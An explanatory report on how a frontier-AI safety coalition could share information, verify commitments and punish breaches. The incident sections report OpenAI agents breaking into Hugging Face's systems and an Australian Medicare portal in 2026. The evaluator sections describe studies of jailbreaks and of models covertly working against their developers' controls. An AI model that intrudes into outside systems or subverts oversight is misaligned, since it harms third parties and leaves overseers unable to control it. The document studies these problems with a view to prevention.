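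The Agentic AI Foundation, which supports open-source software for AI agents, doesn't administer safety commitments, but it does sell votes to its members. Its *Members* page says that top-tier members get a guaranteed seat on the governing board and full voting rights on key decisions, while associate members get neither a seat nor a vote. The top tier is limited to eight companies and costs $350,000 for those already in the Linux Foundation, its parent organisation, and $370,000 for others. A frontier developer could easily afford this, but the foundation lists the tier as unavailable. If a safety coalition also gave its votes to a fixed number of founders, a developer that reached the frontier later would have to obey rules it couldn't vote on.

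## Deciding who receives which safety information

A coalition needs good information to vote well, and rival companies hold much of it. The founders have to decide what each developer must share, with whom and how quickly. A single rule for all information would work badly, because a report that helps one developer fix a fault might help another time its next product launch.

### Six kinds of information

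| Kind | Use to others | Harm if it leaks | Commercial secret inside it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incidents, in which a model does harm or nearly does | The victim can make repairs, and other developers can check their own models | Criminals may try the same thing before the victim has made repairs | What the developer was testing, and how |
| Vulnerabilities, meaning ways round a model's safeguards | The same trick may work on several companies' models | High until the developers fix it | How the safeguards work |
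| Misuse by outsiders | Other developers can recognise the same people | Suspects change their methods, and innocent customers lose privacy | Who the customers are and what they do |
| Dangerous-capability results | Others learn what their own next model may be able to do | Criminals learn which model to use | How good an unreleased model is |
| Safety methods | Others can copy them | Usually low, though some help attackers avoid detection | Research that may also improve the product |
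| Training plans | Rivals can see whether a developer is slowing down | Little direct harm, but rivals may speed up | Launch dates, computing power and strategy |

News of a vulnerability or a suspicious customer quickly loses its value. If developer A bans a customer for seeking help with a weapon, the customer can open an account with developer B the next morning, so a warning sent a month later comes too late. Safety methods stay useful for much longer, so A has time to remove anything that would mainly help B's products before sharing them.

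One event often produces several kinds of information. If an unreleased model gets out of its test environment at developer A, developer B needs to know what to check in its own test environment, but it doesn't need the model's test scores or launch date. The founders can make sharing much easier by asking for the warning separately from the full account of the event.

Deciding who should see dangerous-capability results is hard because publishing them has both benefits and risks. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group founded in 2023, drafted three tiers for results from biological tests. Under the tiers described in its *Annual Report FY 2024-2025* (2025), developers would publish some results, share others only with trusted experts and keep the rest private. One risk the Forum considered is that publicity might alert criminals to a danger they hadn't thought of.

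Developers also need a common idea of which vulnerabilities are urgent. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes a draft scale from the Forum for jailbreaks, which are ways of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. The scale gives each jailbreak between 0 and 3 points on four questions:

- How much does it add to what an attacker can already do?
- How many kinds of attack does it work for?
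- How easy is it to use?
- How easy is it to discover?

The answer to the first question limits the overall rating, so a simple trick that gives attackers nothing new can't rank as critical. Each jailbreak is compared with the tools available at the time, so the same one could get a lower rating in 2028 than in 2026. Anthropic had earlier published its own draft scale, developed with partners in its cybersecurity programme, Glasswing.

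A coalition could use such a scale to set deadlines, for example requiring a warning within 24 hours for a critical jailbreak and a monthly summary for minor ones. It would need another method for biological dangers, because the draft covers only cyberattacks. The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the scale before then.

### What the Frontier Model Forum's members share

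The Forum has six members: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its revenue was $2 million in the 2024 financial year and $3 million in 2025. Each company has one seat on the board, and most of the representatives work on policy or public affairs.

The Frontier Model Forum has so far shared information only among its members. It admits only companies that can develop or deploy frontier models, which it defines as models that outperform every model that has been in wide use for at least 12 months. A developer can therefore be some way behind the leaders and still qualify. xAI and the leading Chinese developers are not members.

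At first, the Forum passed on warnings informally. When Anthropic published several jailbreaks, for example, the Forum helped to notify researchers at other companies. In March 2025 all the members signed a voluntary agreement, after about a year of work with their experts and lawyers. It covers three categories, which Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists:

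- Vulnerabilities include jailbreaks and the deliberate corruption of training data.
- Threats are attempts to gain access to models or manipulate them without permission.
- Capabilities of concern are abilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a model's ability to act on its own.

The agreement has no separate category for incidents, although an incident may reveal a vulnerability or a dangerous capability. It doesn't cover training plans. It covers ordinary misuse only partly, since its definition of a threat concerns attacks on models and doesn't obviously cover a customer who uses a model to write fraudulent emails.

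Suppose developer A finds a jailbreak that probably works on developer B's models. A's staff check that it belongs to one of the three categories, then send it through the Frontier Model Forum's confidential channel. B may use it only for specified purposes, such as strengthening safeguards, designing tests or preparing for incidents. The Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine, all tied to safety or security. They include safety research and training data that fixes known safety gaps, so B has some room to decide which uses qualify.

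The Forum's public descriptions don't give a deadline for A's report or specify whether B learns who sent it. The comment *The Frontier Model Forum exists in part to solve exactly this problem* points out that the full agreement isn't public, so outsiders can't tell how anyone would enforce it. It adds that such a channel could still be useful, because a company's lawyers may let researchers show sensitive safety work to other developers even if they wouldn't approve publishing it.

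By February 2026 members had exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and safety protocols. The Forum had also used the agreement to prepare guidance and test questions for requests that could serve legitimate or harmful ends, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*. In May it reported concrete safety improvements at member companies. These signs are encouraging, but they come from the Forum itself, without figures. Outsiders can't tell how many reports members send each year or whether they share the embarrassing ones.

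The channel is best known for its use against adversarial distillation, in which a company copies a stronger model by training its own on that model's answers, against the owner's terms. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have been sharing information through the Forum to detect Chinese competitors doing this, according to unnamed people quoted in Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026). In *Testimony of Chris Meserole* (2026), the Forum's executive director told a US House subcommittee that copying also harms safety, because the copy gains the original's abilities but not its safeguards.

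He has a point, but reports of copying attempts are the easiest information for rivals to share. Each company wants to stop others from copying its products, and reporting an attempt doesn't make it look careless. The example shows that the channel works when sharing serves both safety and profit. It is much weaker evidence about whether A would report that its own agent had broken into somebody's computer.

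### Passing on a warning without its source

Airlines faced this problem in 1974. A United Airlines crew misunderstood the approach to Dulles airport, near Washington, and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots, but nobody had a system for warning other airlines. About six weeks later a TWA crew made much the same mistake and hit the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

The US aviation regulator, the FAA, set up a reporting programme the next year. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, so NASA, which has no power over pilots, took over the reports in 1976. Its Aviation Safety Reporting System works in four steps:

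1. A pilot, air traffic controller or other aviation worker describes what went wrong and gives a name and contact details on a separate strip.
2. NASA's analysts read the report and may phone the sender with questions. If the danger is urgent, they alert the FAA or whoever else can remove it.
3. They send the strip back with a date stamp and remove names and other details that could identify the people involved.
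4. They add the anonymous report to a public database.

The returned strip also gives pilots a reason to report. If the FAA later finds that the pilot broke a rule, it won't impose a fine or suspension as long as the pilot reported within ten days, did not break the rule deliberately and had no violations in the previous five years. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. NASA now receives roughly 100,000 reports a year.

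Banks have a similar system for cyberattacks. American financial firms set up an information sharing and analysis centre in 1999, and other industries have their own. A bank can report an attack to the centre without other members learning its name. The centre labels each warning with a colour that shows how widely recipients may share it. Meserole wants policymakers to build on such channels because new institutions would take longer to earn trust.

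Both systems depend on having many possible reporters. If a report describes a tired crew landing at night, thousands of crews could have sent it. With only five developers, C can rule itself out and has a one-in-four chance of guessing the sender before reading the report. If the report mentions a kind of agent that only A and B have built, that chance rises to one in two. If the incident has already been in the news, C will know who sent the report.

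People who report safety problems in aviation have less to lose than AI developers do. A pilot who admits a mistake is usually protecting a licence, while an AI developer might be risking a contract or its share price. Airlines already share information about dangers because a crash frightens every airline's passengers, whereas one AI developer's bad news may bring its competitors new customers. Only a government can promise not to use a developer's report as evidence against that developer.

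A neutral hub could help conceal who reported a vulnerability, even with only five developers. It could test the vulnerability on all five developers' models and warn each one whose model failed. The warning would tell a developer about a flaw in its own model without revealing who found it. The hub could also hold less urgent reports for three months and publish them together, or pass on only the resulting advice.

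Accepting reports from outsiders would also help. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) argue in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* that independent researchers have no safe and reliable way to tell companies about the jailbreaks they discover. If a hub took reports from hundreds of researchers, members could no longer assume that a warning came from one of the other four. Employees could use the same channel, although they would need protection from both their employers and the government.

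### When knowing a rival's progress adds to the danger

Hiding the source of a warning protects the developer that sends it. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016) give a different reason for secrecy in *Racing to the Precipice*: everyone may be safer if developers don't know how capable their rivals are.

In their model, each developer has a capability set by chance and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Safety slows it down, so the developer with the highest capability minus safety wins the race. The winner's system then works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. Take the simplest case, in which two developers have capabilities between 0 and 1 and each thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. Their choices depend on what they know:

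| What the developers know | What they choose | Average chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | Each chooses a safety level of 0.5 | 50% |
| Only their own | Each chooses half its capability | 67% |
| Both | The leader chooses safety equal to its lead, and the follower chooses none | 67% |

When a developer knows neither its own capability nor its rival's, cutting safety a little improves its odds of winning only a little, so it cuts safety only to half. When both capabilities are public, the leader knows that the follower will drop all its safeguards to catch up, so the leader can keep only as much safety as its lead allows.

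Real developers have a fair idea of their own capability, but they may not know their rival's. In this example, learning it leaves the average danger unchanged but makes close races more dangerous and uneven races less so. If the leader's capability is 0.7 and the follower's is 0.6, the chance of disaster rises from 65 per cent to 90 per cent. If the follower's is only 0.1, the chance falls to 40 per cent. In all these situations, the developers take fewer risks if they mind losing to each other less.

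*Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) models a race in which a small lead improves the chance of winning but doesn't guarantee it. It finds that races are usually more dangerous when small leads matter more. In the model, rivals take more risks if they learn that they are close and fewer if they learn that they are far apart. This is worrying for the leading American developers, which are rarely far apart.

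More recent work also supports discretion. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) states its finding in its title, which suggests that telling a developer it is losing may itself be dangerous. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), a model of competing states, a confident leader might race because it expects to win, while uncertainty about the technology can leave neither side sure of victory.

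Developers may not volunteer information about their progress. *Dynamic R&D Competition under Uncertainty and Strategic Disclosure* (2016) models a two-stage race in which firms can hide success in the first stage. A rival can benefit from that success only if it comes early in the race. If AI developers behave the same way, they will reveal least about their progress late in the race, when a coalition would most want to know. The paper also mentions research on firms that disclose progress to show strength or to scare cautious competitors into giving up, so an announcement of good results isn't necessarily a sign of openness.

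But secrecy can also keep a race going. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high enough risk of disaster want to stop if, and only if, their rivals do. When they can't see clearly whether a rival has stopped, each holds out in the hope that the other will give up first. Fudenberg and Koh likewise found that pacing breaks down if a firm can hide its progress for long enough. Both results concern information about whether a rival is keeping its promise, which a coalition can share without publishing how capable its members' models are.

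The danger in the race models therefore applies mainly to training plans and dangerous-capability results, because they show how close a rival is. A jailbreak or a suspicious customer reveals little about who is winning. Safety methods probably reduce the danger if they make careful development cheaper, though a method that also improves the product could bring a follower closer to the leader. The founders could divide the information like this:

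| Kind | Who gets the full details | What the other developers get |
|---|---|---|
| Incidents | The victim, and an authority that can act | What to check in their own systems |
| Vulnerabilities | The hub, and developers whose models have the flaw | A severity rating until the flaw is fixed |
| Misuse by outsiders | The hub's security staff, and the police if there may be a crime | Enough to recognise the same people |
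| Dangerous-capability results | The hub or an embedded evaluator | Whether a model has passed an agreed threshold |
| Safety methods | All the developers | The same details |
| Training plans | The hub | Whether a promised pause is in force |

Even the short versions in the last column reveal some information. In coordinated pausing, B has to stop because A's model failed a test, so B learns roughly what A's model can do. The hub could order the pause without naming A, but with five developers B might guess which one failed. The founders have to accept this if they want joint pauses, but they can reduce the harm by making sure that B stops. Competition law may also limit what rivals can tell each other about their plans, which is another reason to send those plans to a hub.

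### Two late discoveries in 2026

OpenAI's agents got into outside computer systems twice in the summer of 2026. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models for other developers, found the first intrusion before OpenAI knew its agents were responsible. The dates come from OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) and Fortune's *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (2026).

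| Date | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announces the attack |
| 20 July | OpenAI finds that its agents were probably responsible and moves to contain them |
| 26 August | OpenAI and outside investigators publish detailed reports |

The second intrusion happened earlier but took much longer to come to light. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending got into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* traced what followed, using emails and text messages that the government released to parliament in November.

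| Date (Australian time) | Medicare portal breach |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent gets into the portal |
| 12 August | OpenAI has recorded the incident by this date, after reviewing past runs of its agents |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public mailbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff see the email |
| 15 September | They confirm the flaw, tell Australia's cyber intelligence agency and take the portal offline |
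| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute hear about it |

OpenAI found no sign that the agent had seen patients' records, and Australian officials rated the impact as low, but the first email came 83 days after the breach. Up to 54 of those days passed before OpenAI recorded the incident, and at least 29 passed afterwards. A strict reporting deadline could have removed most of the 29 days but none of the 54, because a developer can't report an incident it hasn't noticed. OpenAI started its review of past activity only after the Hugging Face attack, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

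OpenAI said it spent the second part of the delay "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. The Frontier Model Forum warns that reports can be unreliable if a deadline is set on the assumption that the company has already found the cause. Developers could avoid this by sending a short notice first and a full explanation later, because a victim can take a website offline without knowing why an agent misbehaved.

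The choice of recipient also delayed the response. Almost 36 hours passed before anyone at Services Australia saw the email, because OpenAI had sent it to an address for tips from the public. The agency took the portal offline the same day it confirmed the flaw.

If the developer had belonged to one of the coalitions in this table, with a duty to send a short notice within three days of recording an incident, its notice of the Medicare breach would have been due by 15 August.

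| Arrangement | Who hears by 15 August | Who may still not know |
|---|---|---|
| Pair (A and B) | B | The victim, the government and C, D and E |
| Neutral hub | The hub | The victim and the other developers, until the hub warns them |
| US government hub | The US agency | Australia, unless the agency passes the notice on |
| Leading developer as hub | The leader, or nobody if its own agent was responsible | Everyone else |
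| Common body | All the members | The victim |

None of these arrangements would automatically include the victim, Services Australia, because it doesn't train AI models. The founders would need to add a separate term requiring the developer to tell the victim first. A hub could help by keeping a list of contacts at governments and large companies. If developer A's agent got into an Australian system, A could then reach the right person without searching for contact details.

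Telling every member at once also has a drawback, because each extra recipient makes a leak more likely and the portal was still open on 15 August. Australian officials worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before they were ready. On 18 September the agency's head of security planned to ask the company not to publish anything without mutual agreement. A short delay is reasonable while the victim makes repairs, but the text should limit it to a fixed number of days, or a victim could use it to hide its poor security.

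In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI had nothing to report until it knew that its agents were involved. When Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July, a hub could have asked all its members to search their records for contact with the company. OpenAI took four more days to link the attack to its agents, and a direct request might have shortened that time. A bilateral agreement could have helped in the same way only if the responsible developer was one of the two parties.

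### What Australia plans to require

Australia responded with a rapid review, which made 18 recommendations. The government accepted them all on 10 November 2026 and announced that it would legislate. The review covers reporting in two ways, according to Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026):

- The government should consider mandatory reporting, with deadlines, for misaligned behaviour and for cyber incidents caused by AI agents.
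- It should explore legal protections for developers that report incidents, near misses and vulnerabilities.

CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website* says companies would have to report immediately when their models go rogue. The government intends this, but it isn't yet law. EconoTimes' *Australia Accepts 18 AI Review Recommendations on Cyber Risks* (2026) notes that the review creates no duty and sets no start date. The government still has to define an incident and decide how quickly a company must report one. It plans to introduce legislation in 2027, with a new regulator and significant penalties.

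The legal protections would resemble part of the aviation system. A parliamentary committee recommended in October that the government limit its use of voluntary reports against the companies that make them. The government had accepted the review's recommendation to explore such protections, but its announcement of the new law didn't mention them. Without these protections, developers have a reason to investigate old incidents in their records slowly, or not to look for them at all.

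OpenAI and Anthropic told the Australian parliament that they would welcome a duty to report intrusions by their agents, according to Computertrends' *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*. A legal duty suits a careful developer because its rivals would have to report their incidents too. But the reports would go to the Australian government, which may not pass them on to other developers. A coalition could solve this by requiring each member to send the coalition's hub a copy of any incident report it makes to a government, with the victim's name removed if necessary.

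## Checking compliance and punishing breaches

A developer can report every accident on time and still break its other promises. If developer A agrees with developer B to keep a new model away from its own researchers for two weeks and then doesn't, there is no victim to complain, and B can't see what A does internally. OpenAI's *Improving verifiability in AI development* includes the question of how a developer can check that its competitors follow best practices and don't cut corners to get ahead.

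Some promises are almost impossible to check without access to a company's internal records. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models*, Jan Leike, a former OpenAI safety researcher, claimed that the company had not kept its pledge to spend at least 20 per cent of its computing resources on safety. Altman then repeated the pledge in 2024.

With other promises, it is easy to see what a company did but hard to judge whether it broke the promise. Under the 2023 White House commitments, companies were to publish reports for all significant new models. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* notes that OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one. Everyone could see that the report was missing, but this was a breach only if GPT-4.1 counts as "significant", and nobody had the job of deciding that. A coalition therefore needs someone with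 access to the facts and someone with the authority to decide whether they amount to a breach.

### METR's team inside Anthropic

Embedded evaluators are meant to provide the access needed to check compliance. Amodei called them the key step for verifying any promise to pace development. They would check commitments, report incidents, and examine both the training process and the finished models. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) reports that his September offer would give evaluators desks, badges, company computers and much the same permissions as Anthropic's own risk teams. They could talk to employees directly and publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information, but not findings just because they were unfavourable. Altman promised that OpenAI would also give evaluators "employee-like access".

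The companies were less generous once they began to negotiate. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two unnamed people who said that as late as 5 October both companies wanted strict control over what evaluators published. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions. It said that evaluators it already knew controlled their own methods and conclusions, but that it kept the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information.

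On 15 October Anthropic announced that six METR employees had moved in. It cannot veto their findings, although it can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to those in public without revealing what they hide. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes three tiers of access that Anthropic is developing:

| Tier | Access | Publication |
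|---|---|---|
| First | One narrow investigation | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed, but Anthropic can redact |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | As in the second tier |

METR is in the third tier. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological threats, is in the first tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic may give SecureBio more access afterwards.

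Even METR can't see customers' data, legally privileged documents or the design of the models. According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic withholds the design because evaluators may also work for its competitors, though Anthropic says it will generally try to share design details when there is a strong enough reason. These limits wouldn't stop METR from checking a promise about how long Anthropic waits before using a new model, because that mainly requires training records and usage logs.

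Six people may be too few. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, the security consultant Jacob Krell points out that large banks have teams of resident examiners and decades of practice. He expects METR's team to spend most of its time keeping up with Anthropic's documents. Krell's firm sells security services, but an earlier investigation supports his view. When researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another non-profit, examined the Hugging Face attack at OpenAI, a planned two-day visit became three visits totalling six days. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They also had to leave much of the reading to AI agents. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt said the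 agents' analysis was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details. Both organisations stood by their findings and praised the access they eventually got.

### OpenAI's November programme

On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations. thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes most of the terms:

| Organisation | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
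| Apollo Research | Whether models covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI selects the staff they may talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training by trial and reward) | One training run; the scope of a second study is still undecided |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests after training | Six weeks; no public results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
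| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. It will test four claims: that training did not reward models for subverting controls, that strong tests don't provoke subversion, that models haven't attempted subversion during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind such an attempt. Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but may not request a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable.

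If an employee tells Apollo something important, Apollo can publish it only if it can establish the fact independently or if OpenAI formally confirms it. This protects OpenAI against office gossip, but it also lets the company keep an accusation that Apollo can't verify independently out of a report by refusing to confirm it. Apollo can still report the refusal, so readers can see that something is missing.

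Critics argue that the programme falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read Slack, where staff discuss their work. Mother Jones reports that each member of the outside team often needs OpenAI's approval. Tomek Korbak, whom OpenAI had recently fired from its safety staff, said the company was quietly abandoning "an awkward overpromise".

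OpenAI replied that the industry has no standards for embedded evaluation yet and that it expects to deepen these relationships. It said evaluators can ask to meet employees not on the approved list, and can ask the company for a statement about anything they learn informally. Infobae's *OpenAI incorporará investigadores externos* (2026) reports that METR can decide what to investigate and how to test the model in its first assessment, so the evaluators have some freedom within narrow limits.

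For a coalition, the most serious gap is that none of the four examines whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, as thezvi points out. METR may learn a great deal about one training run, but if OpenAI had promised its rivals a pause, the rivals would also need to know about every other run. The nearest thing to a check on OpenAI's conduct is a follow-up study that Transluce plans for early 2027, which would look at how test results affect decisions to release a model.

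### One evaluator for each developer or one for all

Anthropic and OpenAI each chose their own evaluators and negotiated their own terms. A developer is likely to share more with people it trusts, and its evaluators can spend months learning how its systems work. But the evaluators know that the company can decline to renew their access. METR takes no payment for its work, according to its *Featured Research*, but it still needs developers to give it access. METR and Redwood worried that a harsh report on the Hugging Face attack might deter developers from inviting outsiders after the next serious incident, and they acknowledged that this influenced some of their decisions in drafting and redacting it.

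The choice of evaluator matters most for the developers that other members trust least. Suppose a strict evaluator finds 80 per cent of breaches and a lenient one finds 30 per cent. A developer that intends to keep its promises loses little by choosing the strict evaluator and gains credibility, while one that intends to cheat would choose the lenient evaluator if it could. If other members can't tell the two evaluators apart, a clean report gives them little reason to trust the developer.

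| | Each developer chooses its own | One evaluator for all |
|---|---|---|
| Depth of access | Can be great, as with METR at Anthropic | Developers may hold back secrets that could reach rivals |
| Comparing members | Hard, because scopes and methods differ | Easy, with the same questions for everyone |
| Pressure to be lenient | One company can end the relationship | One company's departure matters less, unless it pays most of the fees |
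| Mistakes | Different evaluators may miss different things | The same blind spot applies at every developer |

A shared evaluator has partial precedents. In early 2026 METR ran a pilot on the risks from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally, according to FoxxeLabs' *Frontier AI Labs Launch Coordinated Misalignment Risk Assessment Initiative*. METR now also works inside two of these companies, though on very different terms.

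Developers' fear of leaks could prevent this from going further. Reuters reports that the companies discussed barring evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. If that rule applied to whole organisations, METR would have to choose between Anthropic and OpenAI. Anthropic's arrangement suggests a better solution. METR keeps its six-person team there separate from its other staff, including those who work with Anthropic on other projects. A hub could likewise assign a separate team to each of five developers, but give all five teams the same list of promises to check. Each team would tell the other members only whether its developer had kept each promise, broken it or refused access, so they could learn that a developer had stopped training its models without learning how it trains them.

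Legislation could impose common terms. In November, Amodei included embedded evaluators among his five principles for a frontier AI law. In the meantime, the founders can write minimum terms into their text so that no member has to negotiate them alone with a reluctant company. More than 200 researchers have signed a letter that sets out some possible terms, including broad access, independent control of findings and protection from retaliation, according to Reuters.

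### How large a threat has to be

Finding a breach matters only if something follows from it. The simplest punishment is to stop cooperating with the cheat. Let *x* be the weight a developer gives to the next period's profit compared with this period's, which is the same quantity as *δ* in the earlier example of repeated testing. If its partners stop cooperating from the next period onwards, the developer loses *x* + *x*² + *x*³ and so on, which adds up to *x*/(1 − *x*), for every unit of cooperation it used to receive per period. The threat deters a breach if

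one-off gain ≤ *x*/(1 − *x*) × value of cooperation lost per period.

With *x* at 0.8, the factor is 4. In the following illustrative cases, A gains 6 units from each partner it cheats.

| Who stops cooperating with A | Loss per period | Total loss | A's gain | Does the threat work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One partner worth 1 | 1 | 4 | 6 | No |
| Four partners worth 1 each, after A cheats one | 4 | 16 | 6 | Yes |
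| Four partners worth 1 each, after A cheats all four | 4 | 16 | 24 | No |
| One partner worth 5 | 5 | 20 | 6 | Yes |
| Partners worth 1 and 5, after A cheats both | 6 | 24 | 12 | Yes |

Four weak partners can't deter A just by acting together. Their combined threat of 16 is well above the 6 needed to deter it from cheating one of them, but if A expects all four to punish it anyway, it may as well cheat all four. The threat then falls short by the same proportion as it did with a single partner. Pooling works in the last row because the stronger partner can threaten a loss of 20 when 6 would be enough, and its spare 14 covers the 2 that the weaker partner lacks.

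In *Multimarket Contact and Collusive Behavior*, Bernheim and Whinston (1990) worked out this logic for firms that compete in several markets at once. They showed that meeting in more markets does not help identical firms collude if the markets are also identical, but can help when the markets or the firms differ. In *The Role of Multilateral Institutions in International Trade Cooperation*, Maggi (1999) applied similar reasoning to trade agreements and found that punishment by third countries matters most when the power between trading partners is unbalanced.

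A small developer has much less leverage over a leader than the leader has over it. D can hardly threaten A, because A would barely notice losing D's cooperation. If B would also withdraw from A after a breach against D, D gets protection that it could not provide for itself. A coalition of four small developers without B would be much weaker than its size suggests.

However, B may not want to help, because it would have to give up valuable dealings with A over a breach that harmed somebody else. B might prefer to raise the matter privately with A and carry on as before. The agreement can change this by treating any member that keeps dealing with a suspended developer as in breach itself. B also has more reason to help if it expects to need the other members' help one day.

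Deterrence also depends on the chance of detection. In the last row of the table, A gains 12 for certain by breaching and loses 24 only if somebody finds the breach, so the chance of discovery must be at least one half to deter it. The strict evaluator, which finds 80 per cent of breaches, meets that threshold, but the lenient one, which finds 30 per cent, does not.

Slow detection similarly weakens deterrence. If A can cheat both partners for two periods before they notice, its gain rises to 12 + 0.8 × 12 = 21.6. The punishment starts a period later, so it falls to 0.8 × 24 = 19.2. This is less than the gain, so A cheats. This is a good reason to keep evaluators inside a developer all year instead of sending a team once before each release.

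A coalition doesn't have to punish for ever, which matters because evaluators make mistakes. If A's partners suspend cooperation for four periods and then resume, A loses 6 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512 + 0.4096), or about 14.2. That is enough to deter a breach worth 12 if detection is certain and immediate. A three-period suspension wouldn't be enough, because A would lose only about 11.7. If detection is less reliable, the suspension has to be longer.

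Threats to withdraw future cooperation also deter less when AI progress is fast. If *x* fell to 0.6, the factor would be 1.5, and A would gain 12 units from a breach but lose only 9, even if both partners punished it permanently. A breach that might win the whole race would be worth far more than 12. These threats are therefore best for routine promises. A promise to pause near the end of a race needs penalties that apply at once, or inspectors who can catch a breach before the developer benefits from it.

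### A hub as keeper of the record

Partners can punish together only if they all know who cheated. Medieval merchants faced this problem at the Champagne fairs in France, where traders from distant cities might meet once and never again. Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990), in *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, modelled how a private judge could keep them honest without any power to seize goods or imprison anyone:

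1. Before trading, each merchant pays the judge a small fee to find out whether the other has any unpaid judgments.
2. They trade. If one cheats, the other can pay to bring a complaint.
3. The judge decides who was at fault and sets the damages.
4. The guilty merchant can pay or refuse. If he refuses, the judge records the debt and tells anyone who asks about him later.

A merchant who skips the check in the first step can't complain to the judge if his partner cheats him. Without this rule, each trader might leave others to pay the fee, and the judge would have no income and nobody consulting him. Merchants pay their damages because other traders will otherwise refuse to deal with them. Those traders were not involved in the dispute and need not have met one another before.

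A neutral hub for AI could work in much the same way. Before developer A shared a safety tool with developer C, it would ask the hub whether C had any unresolved breaches. If C had broken a promise to developer D and refused to remedy the breach, A would not share the tool. A developer could join by signing with the hub alone, so the coalition would get some of the benefit of pooled punishment without an agreement between every pair of developers.

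The model also covers a judge who threatens honest merchants with a false record unless they pay him. With only five members, favouritism is probably a greater danger than bribery. The hub might, for instance, hesitate to record a breach by its largest funder. It could reduce both dangers by showing the accused developer the evidence and letting an arbitrator review the hub's decision.

An AI developer may never learn that another member of its coalition skipped a safety test, whereas medieval merchants usually knew when someone had cheated them. Developers can't complain about breaches they don't know about, so the embedded evaluators would have to bring many of the complaints.

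### Experiments with punishment

The theory assumes that people punish when they benefit from it and stay honest when they wouldn't benefit from cheating. Laboratory experiments suggest that people punish more readily than the theory assumes. In *Altruistic Punishment in Humans*, Fehr and Gächter (2002) put 240 students into groups of four and gave each 20 units of money. Every unit a student put into a common pot returned 0.4 to each of the four, so the group received 1.6 in total but the giver lost 0.6. The groups changed every round. In some rounds, students could pay 1 unit to reduce another member's money by 3.

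By the last round, more than half of participants gave nothing without punishment, while more than three-quarters gave at least 15 of their 20 units with it. Punishers could not profit from punishing because they would not meet the same people again.

*Antisocial Punishment Across Societies* (Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter, 2008) reports the results of a similar game run in 16 cities. In some cities, people also punished those who had given generously, and cooperation improved much less. This is a particular danger among competing developers, because a developer may profit from hurting a rival even if the rival has done nothing wrong.

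A central institution can punish breaches so that rivals don't have to. Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, let groups of four decide whether to create one. Each person had 20 units and chose whether to join. If everyone who joined then agreed to set up the institution, it made them contribute all their units to a shared pot. Outsiders could keep theirs. Each unit in the pot returned 0.4 units to every person in the group in one version and 0.65 in another.

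| Return per unit | Members | Each member gets | Each outsider gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 3 | 24 | 44 |
| 0.4 | 4 | 32 | – |
| 0.65 | 2 | 26 | 46 |
| 0.65 | 4 | 52 | – |

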